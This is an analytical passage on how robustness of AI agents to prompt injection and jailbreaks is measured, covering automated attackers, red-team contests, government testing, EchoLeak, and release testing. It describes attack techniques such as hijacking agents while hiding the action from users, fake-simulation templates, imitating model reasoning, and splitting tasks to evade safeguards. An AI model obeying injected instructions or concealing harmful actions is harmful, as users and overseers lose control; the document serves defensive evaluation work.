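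The stronger attacker caused most of the second increase. Its success rate against Sonnet 5 was about 65 times the original attacker's. Tests with it also showed a large gap between two models that had looked similar in July, although the diverted requests may account for part of that gap. With probes, the stronger attacker's success rate was 18.2 percent against Opus 5 and 15.8 percent against Sonnet 5.

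Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test, but one much more permissive than anything it expects in practice. The attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, so it may have learned the peculiarities of those scenarios as well as the weaknesses of the models. Testing it on new scenarios would help separate the two. Even so, the original result of 0.56 percent clearly understated how vulnerable Opus 5 was to a better-prepared attacker.

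Training the attacker on older models may have contributed to that. An attacker that practices on Opus 4.8 learns which attacks work on it. If Opus 5 has lost those weaknesses and gained others, the attacker will keep trying the old attacks, and the new model will look safer than it is. Anthropic's description of the July test doesn't name the models that Shade practiced on. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, the improvement from 7.03 to 0.56 percent is partly due to that practice rather than to a safer model.

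Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of attacker strength by pairing several Gemini models as attackers and targets. Each attacker was a swarm of 16 agents that worked in eight teams of two and shared notes and their best attempts. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios that the swarm broke within 150 queries. Google's defenses outside the model were switched off.

| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
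|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The 3.8 Flash model did slightly worse than 3.7 Flash against two of the four attackers and slightly better against the other two. With only 100 scenarios, none of these differences is large enough to show that one model is more secure than the other. If Google had tested each release only with an attacker built on the same model, the attacker's success rate would have risen from 18 percent for 3.7 Flash to 27 percent for 3.8 Flash, and readers might have concluded that security had become worse.

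### Making the results comparable

As with a revised benchmark, the best remedy is to run the new attacker on the old models too. The email team would then have four results, for the old and new versions of the assistant against the old and new attackers. The team could see whether the assistant has improved by comparing versions against the same attacker, and how much stronger the attacks have become by comparing attackers on the same version. Anthropic did most of this in September and now plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test.

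Testers can also freeze one attacker and use it on every release. This takes fewer resources, but the attacker eventually becomes too weak to be informative. All three Flash attackers failed completely against Gemini 4 Argon, so a test that used only them would have missed the 13 scenarios that Argon broke when it attacked itself. A frozen attacker also can't learn during the test. Kurakin's team normally gave the swarm a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When they started with an empty list and let the swarm add to it after each success, Argon's success rate against 3.8 Flash rose from 66 to 95 percent.

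Kurakin and colleagues explain that most researchers withhold their code and attacking models for fear of misuse, so outsiders can rarely freeze or rerun their attackers. The only reproducible open-source attacker the team found succeeded in two of 80 *AgentDojo* scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's defenses on. The team's own version succeeded in six within 25 queries.

Neither remedy corrects for an attacker that has practiced only on older models. To correct for this, testers have to let the attacker train on the new model before the final test. This takes more time and computing power, and before a release only the developer and its chosen testers have the access needed. Reserving some scenarios for the final test would show whether the attacker has learned general weaknesses or just the practice material.

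Every report should also state the attack budget, which includes more than the number of queries. Allowing 320 queries instead of 150 raised Argon's success rate when attacking itself from 13 to 34 percent. Letting the 3.8 Flash attacker read Argon's private reasoning raised that attacker's success rate from zero to 8 percent with no extra queries. Testers should also say which model ran the attack, what it was trained on, what information it had access to, and whether it used what it learned in one scenario in later ones.

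The target's settings need the same care. Anthropic disclosed in September that Gray Swan had mislabeled some earlier tests of Claude 5 models as "without thinking" when the models had in fact used thinking, because a default setting had changed. With thinking off, attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use tests succeeded 3.57 percent of the time, compared with the 0.39 percent reported in July, though the later tests also allowed requests to go to older models.

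## Human red teams, public contests and outside testers

An automated attacker looks for whatever its designers score. If they score only stolen contracts, it will ignore an email that gets the assistant to introduce a scammer as the user's new bank manager. A person testing the same assistant may notice this problem even though nobody listed it. But people differ in skill, effort and motive, so their results are hard to compare.

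### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work. The first is to start with what a system can do and where people use it. The second is that attackers rarely need gradients. The third is that red teaming differs from benchmarking, because benchmarks measure harms that are already defined and can miss new ones that come with new capabilities.

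For example, the team wanted to know what a scammer could do with a persuasive model. The testers wrote a prompt that said nobody would be harmed and described several persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation in a convincing tone. The demonstration does not show how many people would fall for the scam, but it raised a question that replaying old jailbreaks would not have raised.

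In the second case, testers tried a variety of techniques and found that the model was easier to jailbreak with images than with typed text. They only had to add text to a picture and send it, but a program built to rewrite text would never have produced this attack.

The next two lessons are that automation helps a team cover more risks and that human judgment remains crucial. Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source framework for running attacks at scale. The last three are that harmful content is common but hard to measure, that language models amplify old security risks and add new ones, and that the work of securing them never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues support these lessons with case studies rather than a controlled comparison, so they can't show how much more human testers find than automated tools do.

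### A contest to hijack agents unnoticed

In a three-week contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. There were 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operated a computer through its screen. The published success rates leave out four scenarios from an opening round.

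For an attack to succeed, the agent had to do something harmful and then give the user a reply that showed no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because most users read only the final reply, and the full record of an agent's actions is too long to check. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Seven of the 41 scenarios checked only for the harmful action, so the concealment condition seems to have applied to the other 34.

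Participants had more information than most real attackers. They could read the conversation up to the attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. But they could place text in only one spot, and the agent responded only once, so they could not build up an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this kind. That seems too strong, because more skilled participants with the same information could have succeeded more often.

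Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools were the most vulnerable on average, followed by computer-use agents at 3.1 percent and coding agents at 2.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more vulnerable in computer use, at 16.2 percent, than in tool use, at 8.9 percent. For a company that wants the model only for tool use, the 8.9 percent figure is more relevant than the model's overall rate.

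Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, and Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. But the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could add another success by changing a few words of a working attack. The steady rise therefore doesn't mean that people kept finding new weaknesses.

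Dziemian also argues that a 0.5 percent success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The rate is serious, but it applies only to attacks, and nearly all of those inputs will be harmless, so an assistant that reads 2,000 ordinary emails a day will not be hijacked ten times.

### Which attacks transfer

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and tried them on every model. Attacks that had worked on robust models transferred best. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models in this test, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

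Dziemian infers that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. The evidence is weaker than it looks. It includes only 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, and more than half of them failed on at least one other model. Participants could also develop an attack on a weaker model and then refine it until it worked on Opus, in which case it would naturally still work on the weaker one. Even so, if the email assistant's testers have time to try only a few borrowed attacks, they should choose ones that have worked on the most robust model available.

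The replay included Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. Attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time against it and 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison put Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage because some of the attacks had been chosen for working on it. But at most 369 attacks, nine for each of 41 scenarios, were chosen this way. That is 14 percent of the set, too few to explain the whole gap of 29 percentage points, so the newer model probably was more robust.

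One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks using a single template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is a good reason to invite many testers, since one inventive person can find a weakness that many models share. But several models might have looked safer if that person had not taken part.

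Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models confuse the sources of text. It worked only 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.2 percent for all attempts. Most of the models ran with thinking switched off, so its success rate may differ for models that think before they act.

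### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 (0 means no linear relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi.

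With 13 models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a strong tendency for more capable models to be more robust to a slight tendency for them to be less robust. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did better, with rates of 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But only Haiku ran with thinking on, so the three were not tested under quite the same conditions.

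### When players choose their targets

Gray Swan, which hosted that contest, ran another called Hazard Hunt from November 16 to 27, 2026. Of the 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 percent. Gray Swan also lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 successes, apparently for this contest. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once.

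The rate for Nemotron is 38 times the rate for Terra, but the two models may not have faced equally good attackers. Suppose that experts succeed in 4 percent of their attempts and novices in 0.5 percent, whatever the model. If experts make half of the attempts on model A and a tenth of those on model B, the success rates will be

A: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 percent

B: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85 percent

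Model A would look more than twice as vulnerable, although the models are equally robust. Gray Swan hides the models' names, which stops players from choosing by reputation, but players can still notice which model their attacks succeed against and spend their time on it.

Players' choice of targets is unlikely to explain a 38-fold gap. Even if novices never succeeded, experts would have had to make, say, 76 percent of the attempts on Nemotron and only 2 percent of those on Terra. Terra is therefore very probably more robust than Nemotron, though perhaps not 38 times more. Two models with rates of 2 and 3 percent could easily rank in the opposite order in another contest. Organizers could make such comparisons fairer by assigning players to models at random and allowing the same number of attempts at each.

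These rates are not comparable with those from March, because the tasks were different and Gray Swan now counts each message from a user as an attempt. A jailbreak that succeeds on the tenth message now adds nine failures and one success, whereas in March the whole exchange would have counted as one attempt.

Changes in who takes part can also affect a contest's results. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that the best player on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A falling attack success rate could therefore mean that models have improved or that some of the best attackers have stopped playing.

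### Government testers and expert time

Government testers can get much more access than contest players, who usually see only what a customer would see. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also switch off some protections to test others separately, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Seeing that reasoning is especially helpful to an attacker, who can learn why the monitor flagged a request and reword it. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development, and to its classifiers for detecting jailbreaks.

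The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped design the analysis of the March contest and receives its data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests as a complement to fixed tests because leading models increasingly resist known attacks. In its own evaluations, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. In some cases, its testers got the DeepSeek models to send phishing emails, run malware and hand over login details.

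AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than one that works on a single question, because someone planning an attack will have many questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its team had found one in every system it tested, though the time it took varied.

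| System | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models in the 2025 report | Biological misuse | Minutes |
| Later model, released six months afterward | Biological misuse | Several hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Six hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports a roughly 40-fold improvement between the first two models. The 2026 results are less encouraging. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's six-hour jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The security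 company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI showed it, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The earlier tests covered biology and the later ones cybersecurity, so they don't show that progress stopped at a few hours. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few areas. Six hours for cyberattacks could therefore be an improvement on earlier models, but nobody can tell without an earlier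 figure for the same kind of request.

Expert time has an obvious appeal as a measure, since it resembles what an attack would cost a real adversary. But a single search may be short because the testers were lucky. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of work. If two models are equally robust, the probability that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is

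1 / (1 + r)

For r = 40, this is 2.4 percent, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the improvement in the 2025 report. For r = 3, it is 25 percent, so if a developer ran one search on each model and the new one took three times as long to break, that would be only weak evidence that the new model is harder to break.

The measure also depends on the testers' experience and tools. A team that has already broken three of a company's models will probably start on the fourth with better ideas, which makes the new model look weaker. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, testers may need fewer hours to break a model that has not changed.

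The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak also doesn't show how much harm it makes possible. A jailbreak that takes six hours to find and unlocks everything is worse than one that takes ten minutes and yields a single mediocre answer. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to SecurityBrief UK, the score is based on four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and across how many kinds of task.

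GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next model after GPT-5.6, may be harder to break. OpenAI says that the model refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate cannot be converted into hours of expert work. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, does not show whether GPT-6 Astra is harder to break, because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

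### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

The companies being tested provide much of the money for outside testing. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a Gray Swan contest in the fall of 2026, according to Kahn. AISI and several developers sponsored the contest reported in March. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to go easy on its customers. Gray Swan also sells monitoring for agents, so it has a reason to make attacks sound alarming. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

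The nonprofit evaluator Transluce has tried to limit conflicts of interest with published rules. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control, and it discloses how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their staff. In 2025, it received nothing from the companies themselves, but 32 percent of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Disclosure lets readers judge the conflict but doesn't remove it, since losing more than a third of its income would hurt any organization.

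Even a tester with independent funding needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to fix the safeguards before launch. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. When the developer chooses the model, the date and the safeguards, even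 an honest tester may end up answering a question that suits the developer.

Restrictions on publishing make outside results harder to check. Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without guardrails, and the participants sign nondisclosure agreements. After the March contest, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Withholding the other attacks is reasonable because publishing thousands of working attacks would help criminals, but it leaves most researchers unable to check the results in detail.

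Publicly funded test results can also go unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a two-day exercise run by NIST and found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. Testers would be in a stronger position if they agreed with the developer or agency on what they could publish, and when, before anyone knew whether the results would be embarrassing.

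## What is learned from systems in use

Once the email assistant is on sale, its developer can learn from real attackers as well as from testers. Researchers report flaws, logs contain suspicious requests, and occasionally an attack harms a customer. This evidence can cover the complete product in ordinary use, which few laboratory tests do. But usually nobody knows how many attacks people tried, and the evidence leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

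| Source | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws | Flaws that people found and reported | Flaws that finders keep or sell, and usually the failed attempts |
| Vulnerability report | A confirmed flaw and the time it took to fix | How many people exploited the flaw before the fix |
| Traffic monitoring | Requests that a detector flags | Attacks that the detector doesn't recognize |
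| Incident report | Harm that a victim noticed and disclosed | Harm that nobody noticed or traced to the model |
| Scan of the open web | Pages with known kinds of injected instructions | Emails, private pages, new wording, and whether any agent obeyed |

These gaps make it hard to tell whether a product is becoming safer. The number of incidents a developer hears about is roughly

known incidents = attempts × success rate × share detected

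If known incidents fall from 20 in one quarter to 10 in the next, the product may have become twice as hard to attack, attackers may have tried half as often, or they may have become better at avoiding detection. The developer can estimate what share of attacks its monitors detect by sending harmless attacks of its own through the live product and counting how many they catch. The estimate holds only for attacks similar to those the developer sends.

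### A bug bounty that counted the failures

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a one-week bug bounty that recorded failed attempts as well as successes. It was closer to a contest, although Anthropic calls it a live bounty. Expert testers attacked 11 prepared scenarios, of which four covered tool use, four coding and three computer use. The Claude models ran without the probes and harness defenses that protect Anthropic's products.

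The testers competed for a prize pool, whose size Anthropic does not give, and did not know which model they were attacking. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could inflate the count with small variations on one trick, as participants could in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | All surfaces | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
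|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.45% |

The overall rate was 3.08 percent for GPT-5.5, 6.66 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 14.29 percent for the weakest model in the bounty.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied in the bounty, but Opus 4.8 did much worse in the same card's laboratory tests. When the models ran without safeguards and with extended thinking, the automated attacker Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 23 times as often as against Sonnet 5 in coding and three times as often in computer use. In the browser tests, attackers succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in nine against Sonnet 5.

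Part of the explanation is that the card's adaptive laboratory tests did not cover tool use, where Opus 4.8 did better. In coding, Sonnet 5 also did better in the bounty, though only by four to one. The attackers differed too, since Shade had practiced on its coding scenarios and the bounty's testers had a week with new ones. The bounty is probably a better guide to what a skilled newcomer can do quickly, and the Shade tests to what a well-prepared attacker can do. A rate of 0.07 percent is one success in about 1,400 attempts, so the tie in computer use could be based on very few successes.

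### EchoLeak: a flaw in the whole product

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. It searches them for relevant passages and adds those to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could use this process to steal company data by sending a single email, a flaw they named EchoLeak.

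In the EchoLeak attack, if Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering an employee's question, the model could follow the instructions in it, pick out confidential material from the rest of its input and put that material in a web address. Many earlier attacks of this type sent the data to the attacker's server only when the user clicked a link. EchoLeak needed no click, which is possible when an interface automatically loads some outside content, such as images.

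The trust boundary between a stranger's email and the company's private files failed. Copilot had rules about which files each employee could see, but these did not keep the email and the files apart because the employee could see both. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a chain of bypasses that also defeated other defenses, including Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and its redaction of links.

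Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it on June 11. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the main public catalog of software flaws, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

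SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without Microsoft's logs. The flaw stayed open for about four months after it was reported, and a victim who had clicked on nothing would have had little reason to suspect a theft.

A security score for Copilot's model would not have revealed EchoLeak. If the model had followed 2 percent of injected instructions in a laboratory test, its score would have been the same whether or not attackers could get around the link redaction, and whether the model was reading company secrets or public web pages. Microsoft could also have closed the leak without changing the score. To find the flaw by testing, a team would have had to send an email from outside the company, let Copilot retrieve it alongside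 private files, and watch for outgoing web requests.

A design review might have revealed the risk of EchoLeak earlier. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributed the vulnerability to the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum also warns about this combination, which a team can look for before writing any attacks.

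### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited readers of the website Hacker News to attack his email assistant. The assistant, Fiu, ran on the agent software OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone could email it, and the goal was to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Its prompt included about 15 lines of instructions to protect the file and never to run commands or send out data in response to instructions in an email.

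*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that Fiu received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. People posed as administrators, invented emergencies and compliance audits, and wrote in several languages. Google suspended the account because of the traffic. By the time of a later write-up in June, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without obtaining the secret, and Irarrázaval had spent $500 on tokens.

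This is encouraging, because 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, and 6,000 attempts at that rate would have produced about 30 successes. But the contestants knew more about their targets and could practice, while most of Fiu's attackers sent one email and learned little from the result. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

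The mailbox was also unlike a real one. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip emails that it judged to be probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Later attackers may therefore have faced an agent that expected an attack, whereas a real attacker's email would arrive among invoices and meeting requests. An assistant that skipped suspicious messages in an ordinary inbox might also miss some that its user needed.

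None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, but the emails came from curious volunteers and went to one assistant, so they were not a random sample of attacks. If they had been, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.05 percent. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, accepts that developers' training seems to have made injections much harder, but argues that these failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. He still advises against deploying an assistant where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, which seems right because one successful email could be enough.

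### Grading reported jailbreaks

Developers need to decide which reported jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks through the bounty platform HackerOne, and in mid-2026 it published a draft of its CJS severity scale. The grade depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
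- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's four scores to get its level, and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest level, CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Staff can raise a jailbreak's level, for example when no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

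A jailbreak's grade can change even if the model does not. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe when no other tool could find the flaw, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects it. A fall in the number of severe jailbreaks could therefore partly reflect better public tools. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the system under which EchoLeak scored 9.3.

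Secrecy also lowers a jailbreak's grade. A jailbreak gets no points for ease of discovery if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but the grade could rise suddenly if the method leaked, and a criminal might already have found it independently.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack and universal, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra capability. The statement therefore does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, including a universal one that is hard to find. In Anthropic's own test of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times succeeded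 about 4.5 percent of the time.

Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. But in four sessions they obtained a working exploit by splitting the task into requests that looked harmless and using a less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. Traffic monitoring may still miss this method, because a developer that sees only its own model's share of the work may find nothing suspicious.

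Monitoring is more useful for checking a specific claim. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher shared examples of a supposed Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Such a review can miss methods the reviewers do not know to look for.

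Public reports also undercount jailbreaks. 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws, says that when one jailbreak made headlines, it already had 11. 0DIN has a commercial reason to publicize the number, and without severity grades it is hard to tell how much the 11 matter.

### Injected instructions on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report one of the first large-scale measurements of prompt injection on public websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 snapshot by the web archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After they removed tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

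Few of the injections resembled the attacks in laboratory tests. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. More than half aimed to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense. Thousands tried to protect a site's content from AI companies or to expose bots, and about 1,500 tried to promote a product, person or source. Only 13 tried to extract private data. One copied template accounted for half of the 2,042 websites, so even the number of sites is a poor measure of how many people are writing injections.

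Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these injections. Closed models obeyed the injections in five of 800 runs (0.6 percent). Small open models obeyed them 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models could only write summaries, so these figures do not show how often an agent with tools would do something harmful.

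The count is a lower bound because the search could miss injections that use unfamiliar wording or other languages, sit behind a login, or are shown only to AI agents. The count also does not measure how many agents visited the pages.

Prompt injection attacks on the web may be becoming more common and more serious. Google scanned Common Crawl too and found mostly pranks and experiments, but its malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google didn't estimate how common injections are, so the increase could be from a very small base. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two criminal campaigns. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam,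 and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings to make agents more likely to find them.

The 2026 evidence on real attacks is limited. These studies count pages or describe individual campaigns, and none measures how often agents in ordinary use obey a malicious instruction. The evidence is even more limited for the email assistant, because web scans do not cover private mail. Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants, which shows that criminals are trying, but not how many such emails they send or how many work.

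## Building attack tests into training and release

Suppose the email assistant's developer is preparing version 2. If it leaves all security testing until the week before launch, a flaw found then might take a month of retraining to fix. Testing earlier leaves time for repairs, but holding a three-week contest after every edit to the system prompt is impractical. A sensible compromise is to run quick tests often and slow, labor-intensive ones rarely.

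### From the first change to launch

The table shows one way to arrange the tests.

| Stage | Test | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each change to the model, prompt or harness | Replay the old hostile emails | Fix or withdraw the change |
| Each major checkpoint in training | Run an adaptive attacker overnight | Adjust the training or return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Release candidate | Give outside testers the full product and a copy without safeguards | Repair the flaw and let the testers try again |
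| Release gate | Compare the results with limits set in advance | Delay the release or remove the risky feature |
| After launch | Repeat the tests on a schedule and after each reported attack | Patch the product or restore the old version |

The quick tests need a rule for dealing with chance results. If engineers make 20 changes a day and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, they will get about one false alarm a day and may start to ignore all alarms. One remedy that needs few extra runs is to retest only the emails that newly succeeded, sending each one 20 more times to both the old and new versions. An email that works eight times on the new version and never on the old one is worth investigating.

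Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, are worth testing because robustness can fall late in the process, as it did for Tulu 3 in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments. But if a team chooses the checkpoint with the best score, that score tends to understate how often attacks succeed. Suppose attacks succeed 5 percent of the time on all ten checkpoints, and the team makes 200 attempts on each. The average checkpoint will fail ten times, but the luckiest will probably fail only five or six times, so the team will probably report a rate of 3 percent or less. The release gate therefore needs scenarios that nobody used to choose the model.

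Outside testers should receive the version that the developer intends to ship. If the developer changes it afterward, the testers have to repeat some of their work, and they may not get the chance. AISI, for instance, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

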